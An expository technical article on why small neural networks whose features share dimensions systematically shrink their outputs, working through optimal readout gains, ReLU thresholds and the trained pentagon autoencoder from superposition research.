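# Shrinkage and Systematic Underestimation in Neural Networks Whose Features Interfere

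## Features that share dimensions, and what shrinkage means

In statistics, shrinkage means pulling noisy estimates toward a central value, which biases them but can reduce their total error. Small neural networks often develop a similar bias, without anyone designing it in, when they are trained to represent more properties of their input than they have dimensions. Their outputs are then weaker than the true values. A property present at strength 1 may come out at 0.8, and a faint one may come out at zero. Some properties get the same output whatever their strength. Anyone who reads quantities off a network, from its outputs or its internal activity, needs to know when this happens and how large the error is.

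### Features as directions

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into a list of numbers and transforms that list layer by layer. The numbers at an intermediate layer are that layer's hidden activations. If a layer has m activations, together they form a point, or vector, in m-dimensional space.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether a text is in French or how angry it sounds. Its value is zero when the property is absent. The term is hard to define more precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron (a single unit of a layer). They used the last, though they acknowledged that it was slightly circular.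 In small artificial networks, this problem doesn't arise because the researcher invents the features and knows their values on every input. Nobody has a list of the features in a large language model and their values, so researchers can't directly check how far a reading of a feature falls short of its true value.

Most of the theory assumes that each feature has its own direction in the space of hidden activations. Write f₁ for the value of feature 1 and w₁ for its direction, and likewise for the others. The hidden vector h is then a sum:

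h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + … + ξ

The last term, ξ, is whatever the features don't account for. The formula assumes that features add together and that a stronger feature is a longer vector in the same direction. Shrinkage depends heavily on the second assumption, because if length does not represent intensity, it is unclear what it would mean for a value to be too small.

Neither assumption is safe in general. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single vector that steers a language model toward four different tasks, depending on the vector's length when added to the activations. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer toward one task but whose sum steers toward an unrelated third task. An optimization procedure searched for these vectors, so they show what a model's later layers can do with a direction, not what they usually do. Hewitt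 also allows that some directions may behave linearly. Still, in a large model the arrow picture needs to be checked for each feature before measuring its length.

A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with m. Superposition is the use of these overlapping directions to represent more features than there are dimensions. The overlap causes interference, which Elhage and colleagues describe as "one feature activating looks like other features slightly activating". How often this happens depends on sparsity, which is how rarely a feature is active, meaning nonzero. When the probability p that a feature is active is small, two features are seldom active together, so they seldom disturb each other's values.

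*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), adopts a stricter definition of superposition, in which feature directions must overlap and one decoder must also recover every feature in the set to within a stated tolerance. If the directions overlap so much that no decoder can separate the features, the network has lost information, and this doesn't count as superposition. The survey also warns against diagnosing superposition from neurons that respond to several unrelated things. For example, if two features have perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes, each neuron responds to both features, but neither feature leaks into the other.

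### What a readout picks up

A readout is any function that estimates a feature's value from the hidden activations. The next layer of the network may contain one, or a researcher may fit one afterwards. A linear readout of feature 1 uses a direction v₁ and takes its dot product with h, multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the results. Putting the sum for h into that product gives

v₁·h = (v₁·w₁)f₁ + [(v₁·w₂)f₂ + (v₁·w₃)f₃ + …] + v₁·ξ

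Shi and colleagues call the three parts signal, cross-talk and residual. The signal is the feature's true value multiplied by the gain, v₁·w₁. Cross-talk, or interference, is the combined contribution of all other active features whose directions overlap the readout's. The residual is the contribution of ξ.

Cross-talk scatters readings, but on its own it usually does not make them too small. If the features are independent of one another, the other features contribute the same amount on average whether f₁ is 0.2 or 0.9. Cross-talk may then shift all the readings by a constant, but a plot of average reading against true value keeps a slope equal to the gain. Readings shrink only if something lowers the gain or bends the line. In a trained network, training does this, because a lower gain can reduce the total error.

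This argument fails when features are correlated, because cross-talk then rises or falls with f₁. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes arrangements in which this helps, because features that vary together have directions that reinforce one another. Interference then adds to the signal, and less of it needs to be suppressed.

Networks also rarely use a linear readout alone. Many add a constant, the bias, to the readout and then apply a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the directions and biases to lower a loss, which in this research is usually mean squared error, the average squared difference between output and true value. Because of the squaring, an error of 0.2 adds four times as much to the loss as an error of 0.1. The average includes inactive features, which are the great majority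 when features are sparse, so small leaks into many outputs that should be zero can raise the loss more than one visible shortfall.

### Three directions in a plane

The smallest interesting case has three features and two dimensions. The features' directions have length 1 and lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −1/2. No other arrangement of three unit directions in a plane has a smaller total squared dot product. For d unit directions in m dimensions, the squared dot products, counting each pair in both orders, add up to at least d(d − m)/m. That minimum is 1.5 here, and the six squared dot products of 1/4 add up to exactly 1.5. Elhage and colleagues found triangles of this kind in networks they trained.

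We assume that feature values are zero or positive and that each readout uses its own feature's direction, so every gain is 1. Readout 1 then returns f₁ − (f₂ + f₃)/2, and the other two readouts have the same form.

| True values | Linear readouts | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| t, 0, 0 | t, −t/2, −t/2 | t, 0, 0 |
| t, t, 0 | t/2, t/2, −t | t/2, t/2, 0 |
| t, t/2, 0 | 3t/4, 0, −3t/4 | 3t/4, 0, 0 |
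| t, t, t | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the cross-talk is negative, so the ReLU removes it and the feature is recovered exactly at any strength. When two features are equally active, each comes out at half its value. If one is half as strong as the other, the weaker one's output is zero. When all three are equally active, the arrows cancel and the hidden vector is zero, as it is for an empty input. Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder can tell those two inputs apart.

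*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of what single neurons in language models encode, uses "alternating interference" for a leak from feature B while feature A is off, and "simultaneous interference" for the disturbance when both are on. A nonlinearity can filter out alternating interference fairly easily, since it only has to separate weak readings from strong ones. Simultaneous interference is much harder to undo, and small trained networks seem to avoid arrangements that produce a lot of it.

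How often the lower rows of the table occur depends on sparsity. If the three features are independent and p is 0.05, an active feature is the only active one about 90 percent of the time. At p = 0.5 the figure is 25 percent. In wide layers, a small p prevents less interference than this example suggests, because interference depends on the number of overlapping features active together. Among 10,000 features with p = 0.01, about 100 are active on a typical input. Elhage and colleagues observed that features in their small networks were often arranged so that each interfered with only a few others, which makes it rare for many interfering features to be active at once.

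The readings in the second row are half what they should be, even though the readout's gain has not been reduced. When only one feature is active at a time, the triangle returns every value correctly. A test that varies one feature while holding the rest at zero can therefore miss errors that appear on ordinary inputs, and low readings on ordinary inputs do not show that the readout has a low gain.

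### Three patterns of shrinkage

In neural networks, shrinkage is a systematic pull of estimates toward zero or toward the average. A simple way to measure it is to plot the output against the true value and take the slope, called the response slope. A slope of 1 means that the output changes by the same amount as the feature, and a slope below 1 means shrinkage. The invented figures below show how different kinds of pull affect estimates of the same six true values.

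| True value | Multiplied by 0.8 | Lowered by 0.3, then cut at zero | Constant 0.5 | Moved halfway to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Response slope | 0.8 | 0 up to 0.3, then 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The simplest pattern is to scale every value down. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) observed this in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. They trained a network with 50 neurons to handle 100 features, then activated each feature alone and plotted the corresponding output. The average slope was about 0.81, almost identical across features, and they attribute the shortfall to interference.

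A negative bias before a ReLU cuts small values to zero. A network might acquire such a bias to remove interference between features. For example, if five features have unit directions spread evenly over a plane, neighbors are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of about 0.31, so a feature active at 1 produces a reading of 0.31 for each neighbor. A ReLU alone lets this interference through because it is positive, but a bias of −0.31 removes it. Unless another weight compensates, the same bias also lowers the active feature's own output by 0.31 and erases any value weaker than that.

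In the third pattern, the output no longer depends on the feature. A network that gives a feature no direction can still use the bias to output a constant, and the best constant under squared error is the feature's average. The 0.5 in the table is the best constant for a feature spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every input. For a sparse feature, the best constant is much closer to zero. It is 0.025 when p = 0.05 and the feature averages 0.5 when active. The output is then far too low for nearly every active value and slightly too high when the feature is zero, as it usually is.

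A single slope can hide the difference between these patterns. A straight line fitted through the six points of the thresholded column has a slope of about 0.74, close to the scaled column's 0.8, even though the scaled outputs are proportional to the true values and the thresholded outputs have lost the weakest ones. The difference affects whether the outputs can be corrected. Dividing by 0.8 corrects the scaled outputs exactly, but adding 0.3 corrects the thresholded outputs only above the threshold. No adjustment to a constant output can recover the value it replaced.

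"Underestimation" accurately describes positive features pulled toward zero, but not a pull toward the average, which raises low values and lowers high ones, as in the last column, and may leave the mean of all the estimates correct. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, report this two-sided error in all 15 language models they asked to estimate real-world quantities, but do not identify its cause.

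### Whether large models share dimensions

The mechanism requires overlapping directions, and researchers disagree about how much large models rely on them. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the muddled neurons of an early image network. It estimates that roughly 90 percent of neurons in one open language model have one main function, when positive and negative activations are counted separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to a language model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of sampled cases.

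Those findings concern neurons, and interference could still arise elsewhere, such as in the residual stream, the shared vector that each layer of a language model reads and adds to. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in that stream but not in the neurons, partly because overlap everywhere would create too much noise. Both can be true because a neuron with a single clear function still writes along some direction in the stream. A large model has many more neurons across its layers than the stream has dimensions, so those directions cannot all be perpendicular.

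Overlap alone, however, does not lower a gain, as the case of independent features showed. It is still unclear when interference leads training to scale values down, cut them off or replace them with a default. It is also unclear whether interference is an important cause of low readings in large models, where noisy data or a cautious but correct estimate could produce the same result.

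## Why turning a readout down can reduce its error

Interference between independent features leaves a readout's gain unchanged but changes which gain gives the smallest error. A linear readout returns the sum of the feature's signal and the cross-talk, so turning it down shrinks both by the same factor. Squared error counts both the lost signal and the remaining cross-talk. For a small reduction from a gain of 1, the error from lost signal grows with the square of the reduction, while the error from cross-talk falls roughly in proportion to the reduction. Under squared error, the best gain is therefore below 1 whenever there is any cross-talk unrelated to the feature.

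### The best gain

Suppose that every feature has a direction of length 1 and that the features are uncorrelated. Suppose also that each has an average of zero and that all have the same variance, which is the average squared distance from the average. Read feature 1 along its own direction and multiply the result by g. The estimate is

g[f₁ + (w₁·w₂)f₂ + (w₁·w₃)f₃ + …]

This estimate misses a fraction 1 − g of the signal and contains g times the cross-talk. Because the features are uncorrelated, the mean squares of these two errors simply add up. In units of the features' variance,

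error = (1 − g)² + g²R

where R is the sum of the squared overlaps, (w₁·w₂)² + (w₁·w₃)² + …. The derivative with respect to g is −2(1 − g) + 2gR, which is zero when

g* = 1/(1 + R)

At this gain the error is R/(1 + R), which equals 1 − g*, so a best gain of 0.8 means an error of 0.2. For comparison, always answering zero gives an error of 1.

The formula does not contain p, the probability that a feature is active, because lost signal adds error only when feature 1 is active and cross-talk adds error only when an overlapping feature is active. If all features become ten times rarer, both contributions to the average error fall tenfold and the best gain stays the same. Elhage and colleagues also note that the solution of their linear network does not depend on sparsity, as long as training optimizes it well enough. The best gain does depend on p if the activations also contain noise from outside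 the features. That noise does not become rarer when the features do, so sparser features have a lower best gain.

If a feature has a nonzero average, the readout can add a constant that restores the average, and the formula then applies to deviations from it. Estimates then move toward the feature's average instead of toward zero. For a sparse positive feature, that average is close to zero, so the difference is small. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* gives the constant for a linear autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input.

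Statisticians make the same trade on purpose. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large coefficients to the squared error, and the expression (1 − g)² + g²R is the ridge objective for one coefficient, g, with a penalty of strength R. The overlaps set the penalty here, while in ridge regression the analyst chooses it. James-Stein estimation also uses shrinkage, for problems with one noisy measurement of each of three or more unrelated quantities. In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein proved that pulling all the measurements toward a fixed point, by an amount computed from the measurements themselves, lowers the expected total squared error whatever the true values are. The gain g* is the signal's share of the reading's total variance, so it needs the stronger assumption that the variances are known. A network can learn that share from its training data.

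### Five features in a plane

Five unit directions spread evenly over a plane point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Each has an overlap of 0.31 with its two neighbors and −0.81 with the other two. The squared overlaps are about 0.095 and 0.655, each occurring twice, so their sum is R = 1.5. The best gain is 1/(1 + R) = 1/2.5 = 0.4.

| Gain | Error from lost signal | Error from cross-talk | Total error |
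|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At full gain the readout has an error of 1.5, which is worse than the error of 1 from always answering zero. Turning the gain down to 0.4 reduces the error to 0.6, but a feature with strength 1, active on its own, then comes out at 0.4. The pentagons that Elhage and colleagues found in trained networks shrink much less, because those networks have a ReLU after the readout.

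Turning the readout down brings its values closer to the true ones on average, but it adds no information. The readings still rank inputs in the same order, and their correlation with the feature is unchanged. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) defines a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension that the network devotes to it. The paper shows that, for uncorrelated features of equal variance, capacity equals the squared correlation between the feature and a readout along its own direction. For directions of length 1, capacity is 1/(1 + R). Each feature in the pentagon has a capacity of 0.4, which is also the best gain for reading it.

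Comparing raw cross-talk can therefore mislead. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) gives an example with three directions 120 degrees apart, read with gains of 1/10, 1/20 and 1/20. The largest leak is only 1/20, but rescaling each readout to a gain of 1 brings it back to 1/2, the original value for the triangle. The paper reports that gradient-based training reduces raw cross-talk by lowering the gain when nothing holds the gain fixed.

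### More features than dimensions

Dividing the minimum total of squared overlaps for d unit directions in m dimensions, d(d − m)/m, by the number of features shows that R is at least d/m − 1 on average. When the directions are spread evenly through the space, as in the triangle and the pentagon, R equals d/m − 1 for every feature, and the best gain becomes

g* = m/d

It is 2/3 for the triangle and 2/5 for the pentagon. With ten times as many features as dimensions, it would be a tenth.

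Shi and colleagues reach the same result by comparing the total error of two kinds of linear readout, again for uncorrelated features of equal variance. Reading every feature along its own direction at full gain gives a total error of at least d(d − m)/m. The best linear readout, which may use any directions, gives d − m. For the pentagon these totals are 7.5 and 3. When the features are evenly spread, the best readout uses the features' own directions multiplied by m/d, so the whole improvement comes from turning the readouts down.

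If the features are spread unevenly, the best readout also tilts away from crowded directions, and the gains differ from feature to feature. Borobia and colleagues show that if the feature directions span the whole space, the gains add up to m, so their average is m/d. Under these assumptions, rearranging the directions can move shrinkage from one feature to another but cannot change the total.

How much the gains would vary in practice depends on the directions a model has learned. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 released sets of directions. Twenty-four came from sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few learned features, and 16 came from layers of a language model. The sets had between 4.5 and 85 times as many directions as dimensions, which implies average gains between about 0.22 and 0.012. The standard deviation of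 the gains was 9 to 47 percent of their average, compared with 0.5 to 2 percent for random directions, so no single multiplier would correct all the readings. These figures describe the geometry of the directions and don't measure shrinkage in the models, where features are correlated and vary by different amounts, and where few readings come from this kind of readout.

The average gain is fixed, but sharing it equally among the features does not lower the total squared error of a linear readout. In the pentagon, five features each have an error of 0.6, for a total of 3. If a network instead gave two features a dimension each and ignored the other three, it would read those two perfectly and the total error would still be 3. The gains would be 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which also average 0.4.

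Linda and Phil, in a forum post about choosing a loss for such experiments, find the same tie when exactly one feature is active at a time. They calculated that a triangle in two dimensions and a tetrahedron in three, each with its best gain, have the same loss as ignoring one feature. They also trained small linear autoencoders with three to five features and two dimensions. Under squared error, the directions followed no consistent pattern across runs, and some nearly coincided. Their general claim that overlapping directions never beat separate ones under squared error with a linear readout rests partly on such small cases. In the simpler setting of uncorrelated features with equal variance, the claim follows directly from the total of d − m.

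### What the loss pulls estimates toward

Squared error also determines where shrunken estimates end up. Take a feature that is 1 with probability 0.02 and otherwise 0, and suppose that the activations contain no information about it, so the readout can only output a constant c. If the loss is the average error raised to the power q, the constant should minimize

0.02(1 − c)^q + 0.98c^q

Squared error is minimized at c = 0.02, the feature's average. For larger exponents q, setting the derivative to zero gives c/(1 − c) = (0.02/0.98)^(1/(q − 1)).

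| Exponent q | Best constant |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 0.36 |

As the exponent in the loss grows, large errors dominate and the best constant approaches 0.5, halfway between the two possible values. Under fourth-power error, the best constant is about ten times the feature's average, which is too high on 98 percent of inputs and far too low on the rest. The pull toward the average is therefore a property of squared error, and if a network's default output is well above a feature's average, the loss should be checked first.

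The exponent also changes the best gain. Suppose one feature is active at strength 1 and every readout has gain g. The active feature's output falls short by 1 − g, and each other output receives g times its overlap with the active feature. The squares of these errors add up to (1 − g)² + g²R, as before, but this is now the total error over all outputs caused by one active feature. If we add up fourth powers instead, the best gain is 1/(1 + Q^(1/3)), where Q is the sum of the overlaps' fourth powers. For the pentagon, this raises the best gain from 0.4 to 0.51.

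The difference is greater when a feature has many small overlaps. For example, 100 features can be arranged in 50 dimensions so that every pair has an overlap of about 0.1 in size. At full gain, an active feature then leaks about 0.1 into each of the 99 other outputs. The squares of these leaks add up to about 1, which equals the squared error from losing the feature, so the best gain under squared error is 0.5. Their fourth powers add up to only about 0.01, so the best gain under fourth-power error is 0.82.

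Fourth-power loss also favors sharing dimensions over ignoring features, while the two have equal squared error. Giving 50 of the 100 features a dimension each leaves the other 50 with an error of 1 whenever they are active, so the loss per active feature averages 0.5 under either exponent. Sharing the dimensions also gives a loss of 0.5 under squared error, but under fourth-power error it shrinks every feature a little and the loss is only about 0.006.

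Experiments support this. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found shared solutions at every exponent they tried above 2. Borobia and colleagues trained small networks and calculated how much cross-talk would remain if the best linear readout were rescaled to full gain. It was 19 to 32 times the theoretical minimum for networks trained on squared error, and within 0.02 percent of the minimum for those trained on fourth-power error. Reaching the minimum requires every feature to have the same gain before rescaling, while a ratio as high as 19 means that some features have hardly any gain.

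A loss can also leave out part of the error. *Alternative Models of Superposition* describes a small autoencoder whose loss concentrates on reconstructing active features, so leaks into inactive outputs no longer matter. In the linear case with independent features, suppose the loss counts error only on active features. Whenever feature 1 is active, the loss includes its lost signal, but it includes cross-talk from another feature only in the fraction p of those cases where that feature is active too. The best gain becomes 1/(1 + pR). For the pentagon with p = 0.05, it is 0.93, compared with 0.4 when inactive outputs count. Most of the shrinkage in the linear pentagon therefore reduces error on outputs that should be zero.

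### Removing cross-talk without scaling

So far we have assumed a linear readout. A nonlinear readout can treat readings differently depending on their strength or sign, and may not need to turn anything down. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two features share one dimension. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and they point in opposite directions, so the hidden activation is f₁ − f₂. The best linear readout has a gain of 0.5 and explains half of each feature's variance, however sparse the features are. A ReLU readout at full gain assigns positive activations to feature 1 and negative ones to feature 2. It fails only when both features are active, because they cancel and both outputs are zero. It explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, where p is the probability that a feature is active. This is about 0.95 at p = 0.05 and 0.99 at p = 0.01.

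The same reasoning changes the best gain for the pentagon. Suppose that feature values are positive and so sparse that two are almost never active together. An active feature leaks a positive amount into its two neighbors and a negative amount into the other two outputs. The ReLU removes the negative leaks, which are much larger than the positive ones. The squares of the two remaining overlaps, 0.31 each, sum to 0.19, so the best gain rises from 0.4 to 0.84. The error summed over all five outputs falls from 0.6 to 0.16. A negative bias can remove the positive leaks too, but it also lowers the signal.

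Sparsity affects the error here in a way that it did not for linear readouts. Cross-talk that reaches an inactive output can often be filtered out, so the remaining errors tend to require two features to be active together. As features become sparser, this happens in proportion to p², so it becomes rare much faster than the activation of a single feature, which is proportional to p.

Scherlis and colleagues derive a similar effect exactly for a different kind of network. It squares its hidden values and has to output a weighted sum of the features' squares. Interference in this network comes from products of two different features, and a product is zero unless both are active. For a feature with capacity C, the best gain is

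(k − 1)/(k − 3 + 2/C)

where k is the kurtosis, a measure of how much of a variable's spread comes from rare extreme values. Normally distributed features have k = 3, and the best gain is then C, the same as for a linear readout along a feature's own direction. Sparse features have a much higher kurtosis. Take C = 0.4, as in the pentagon, with features spread evenly over positive and negative values when active. The best gain is 0.92 at p = 0.05 and 0.98 at p = 0.01. In this network sparsity alone nearly abolishes shrinkage, although the directions overlap as much as before.

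### Interference that reinforces the signal

The derivation of g* also assumed uncorrelated features. Suppose two features with equal variance and zero mean are stored in one dimension, along directions that point the same way and have length 1/√2 (about 0.71). Reading either feature along its own direction returns (f₁ + f₂)/2, so the feature's own gain is 0.5 and the other feature contributes cross-talk. If the two features always have the same value, the cross-talk replaces the half that the gain removed, and the output is correct. The response slope is 0.9 and the error is 0.1 when the correlation is 0.8, while both are 0.5 when the features are uncorrelated.

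Activating one feature alone would give a gain of 0.5 in all three cases, which would suggest severe shrinkage in a readout that is accurate on ordinary inputs. Single-feature tests had the opposite problem in the triangle with a ReLU, where they missed errors that occurred on ordinary inputs.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* derives the general result that a linear autoencoder with m dimensions can reproduce d features exactly if m underlying patterns account for all their variation. Each feature's own gain is the squared length of its direction. These gains still add up to m, so most are below 1, and interference from correlated features supplies the rest of each feature's value. This solution also needs smaller weights, because the squared lengths of its directions add up to m, compared with about d for a network that keeps every direction at length 1 and filters interference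 with a ReLU. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, therefore favors solutions in which correlated features help reconstruct one another.

The paper's experiments use autoencoders with a ReLU, so the networks could have filtered all interference instead. The first test used 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a circle, with each feature most strongly correlated with its neighbors. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle, as a linear network did. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in pairs of opposite directions, and the ReLU removed the negative interference. How tightly a network has to compress its features can determine whether interference helps or has to be filtered.

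In the main experiments, each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a Wikipedia passage, and the network had to reproduce it through a much narrower layer. Related words formed clusters when the layer had 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay. The months formed a circle, as their correlations in the text would suggest. A linear readout explained 98 percent of the variance in the month words even though no month's direction was perpendicular to all the others.

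The clearest example is the word "Beatles." When it was the only active word, the network's reconstruction was hardly better than always predicting the word's average value. On ordinary passages the network explained more than half of the variance, because related words added to the reading. Context improved the reconstruction in 81 percent of the held-out passages that contained the word. In passages with similar context but no "Beatles," the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed the false reading.

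Most words did not benefit from interference in this way. In a network with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words passed a test of linear readability, meaning that a linear readout explained at least half of their variance. Another 4,073 could be recovered only with a nonlinear readout. Some of the 522 may not have benefited from interference either, since a frequent word with a direction almost to itself would also pass. Words that do rely on context are read less accurately when the context is unfamiliar. According to the paper, interference lines up less well with the signal when correlations differ from those in training. If a passage mentioned the Beatles among unrelated words, the reading for "Beatles" would therefore tend to be too low.

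## Thresholds and default values in trained autoencoders

A negative bias that removes leaks between features also reduces the signal. Training can offset this loss by raising the gain, so the size of the bias alone does not show how much the network underestimates. The best-studied example is a small autoencoder from *Toy Models of Superposition*, whose best weights and errors can be calculated exactly when features are very sparse.

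### The 2022 autoencoder

The network takes a list of feature values, x, compresses it into a shorter list of hidden activations, h, and tries to reproduce the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is one feature's direction. Wᵀ is the same matrix with rows and columns swapped, so the network reads every feature along the direction that stores it. The list b contains one bias for each output. Written out, the first output is

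x′₁ = ReLU(|w₁|²x₁ + (w₁·w₂)x₂ + (w₁·w₃)x₃ + … + b₁)

The gain is the squared length of the feature's direction. Lengthening every direction by the same factor raises the gains and the leaks in the same proportion.

Elhage and colleagues generated synthetic data in which each feature is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The loss is the sum of the outputs' squared errors, each weighted by an importance that the researcher chooses. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI, among others, reproduced their basic results.

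The paper gives two reasons for including a bias. If a network does not represent a feature, it can use a positive bias to output the feature's average as a default value. It can also use a negative bias as a threshold that discards small amounts of noise.

To see when a threshold is useful, Elhage and colleagues split the loss by the number of active features. As features become sparser, inputs with one active feature or none dominate the loss. An input with no active features produces an error only where a bias is positive, because a zero or negative bias gives the correct output of zero. When one feature is active, a negative leak causes no error because the ReLU sets it to zero. Only positive leaks need a negative bias.

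This favors directions that overlap negatively or not at all. In a plane, at most four directions can avoid positive overlap with one another, so a fifth makes some positive leakage unavoidable. The four directions form a square of two opposite pairs. With length 1 and no bias, they reproduce any single active feature exactly.

### The trained pentagon

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) derived an exact formula for the loss when every input has exactly one active feature and all features are equally important. They wanted to explain sudden drops in the loss during training, but the formula can also be used to calculate the size of each error.

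In a regular pentagon, all five directions have the same length and all five outputs have the same bias, b. If one feature is active at strength v, its own output is ReLU(gv + b), where g is the gain. Each of the two neighboring outputs is ReLU(av + b), where a = g cos 72°, or about 0.31g, is the leak per unit of strength. The other two outputs are zero because their leaks are negative.

The active feature's output stays at zero until v reaches t = −b/g. Averaged over all values of v, its squared error is

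∫₀ᵗ v² dv + ∫ₜ¹ (v − gv − b)² dv

As long as the bias does not remove the leak completely, the squared error in each neighboring output is

(a + b)³/(3a)

Chen and colleagues found that the best length is 1.17046 and the best bias is −0.28230. These values give a gain of 1.37 and a leak of 0.42. The first expression gives an error of 0.01141, and the second gives 0.00221 for each of the two neighbors. The total, 0.015825, matches the loss of 0.01583 they report for a network with five features.

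If the network has six features and the sixth gets neither a direction nor a positive bias, the output for that feature is always zero. Its squared error when active averages 1/3. The loss is therefore (5 × 0.015825 + 1/3)/6 = 0.06874, which again matches the reported figure. The omitted feature accounts for about four-fifths of this loss.

Elhage and colleagues explained that the pentagon's directions are longer than 1 because the network adds a slight negative bias to cut off positive interference and then lengthens the directions to compensate. But their printed formula for the length, 1/(1 − b), does not match the exact solution. It gives 0.78 for a bias of −0.28, or 1.39 if b stands for the size of the bias.

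Chen and colleagues' formula also shows why the network needs both adjustments. The table applies it to a five-feature pentagon with other combinations of gain and bias.

| Adjustment | Gain | Bias | Error in active output | Error from leaks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0637 | 0.0637 |
| Bias removes all leaks | 1 | −0.31 | 0.0758 | 0 | 0.0758 |
| Lower gain only | 0.84 | 0 | 0.0086 | 0.0449 | 0.0535 |
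| Bias removes all leaks, gain compensates | 1.67 | −0.52 | 0.0263 | 0 | 0.0263 |
| Best combination | 1.37 | −0.28 | 0.0114 | 0.0044 | 0.0158 |

Removing the leaks with a bias alone is worse than leaving them, because the bias lowers active values above 0.31 by 0.31 and sets the rest to zero. Reducing the gain helps a little. Combining a negative bias with a higher gain works much better, because it separates weak readings from strong ones and then restores most of the strong ones. The best combination still leaks, but a neighbor's output stays at zero until the active feature reaches about 0.67 and never rises above 0.14.

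*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* describes the usual solution for sparse, weakly correlated features as a gain of about 1 and a bias that makes the average leak negligible. In the pentagon, that combination has the highest loss in the table. The description fits wide layers better, because individual overlaps there can be much smaller than 0.31 and a slight bias is enough.

### Low, accurate and high outputs

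A feature active on its own in the trained pentagon produces the output ReLU(1.37v − 0.28).

| True value | Output |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.54 |
| 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.8 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 1.09 |

The network outputs zero for values below about 0.21, underestimates values from there to about 0.76, and overestimates higher values. Since active values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it underestimates about 76 percent of them, and its average output is 0.43 when the average true value is 0.50. By contrast, the best linear readout of a pentagon has a gain of 0.4, so it would underestimate every feature active on its own.

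The response slope depends heavily on which inputs are included in the fit. Above the threshold, the slope is 1.37. A straight line fitted to all active values has a slope of 1.22, which would normally suggest that the network exaggerates, but the average output is too low. Including the inputs on which the feature is absent reduces the slope to 0.95, because a few of them produce positive leaks and many produce zero. By contrast, the network that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained scales its outputs down without a visible threshold.

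Changing the bias slightly affects an output only on inputs where that output is positive. When the bias minimizes the loss, the errors on those inputs must therefore add up to zero, so positive outputs are correct on average. In the pentagon, the low outputs for middling values outweigh the high outputs for strong ones, and leaks from neighboring features make up the difference exactly. Over all inputs, a feature's output averages 0.096, compared with a true average of 0.1, and this shortfall comes entirely from values below the threshold.

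More crowding raises the threshold. If all six features share the plane as a hexagon, Chen and colleagues give a best length of 1.32053 and a best bias of −0.61814. The response to a value v becomes ReLU(1.74v − 0.62), which is zero for values below about 0.35 and too high for those above 0.83. The average output for an active feature falls to 0.36. The total loss still drops from 0.06874 to 0.04819, because distorting six features adds less loss than distorting five and omitting one.

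Training does not necessarily find that solution. Chen and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 examples, starting near the square arrangement, and some moved on to the pentagon. They saw none move from the pentagon to the hexagon, though they say this may happen rarely. When they instead sampled sets of weights with a probability that depends on how well the weights fit the data, the hexagon became the most common arrangement once the data set had between 600 and 700 examples. The amount of shrinkage in a trained network can therefore depend on where training stopped as well as on the data and the loss.

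Even the five-feature pentagon takes some effort to obtain. Elhage and colleagues found two-dimensional networks unusually hard to train, so they trained each one several times and kept the run with the lowest loss. *Alternative Models of Superposition* notes that trained networks do not always represent all five features.

### A default for the missing feature

When six features include one without a direction, the network can still improve that feature's output. Suppose it always outputs a constant c. The feature is active on one input in six, where the average squared error is 1/3 − c + c². On the other five-sixths of inputs the error is c². The overall error is

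(1/6)(1/3 − c + c²) + (5/6)c² = 1/18 − c/6 + c²

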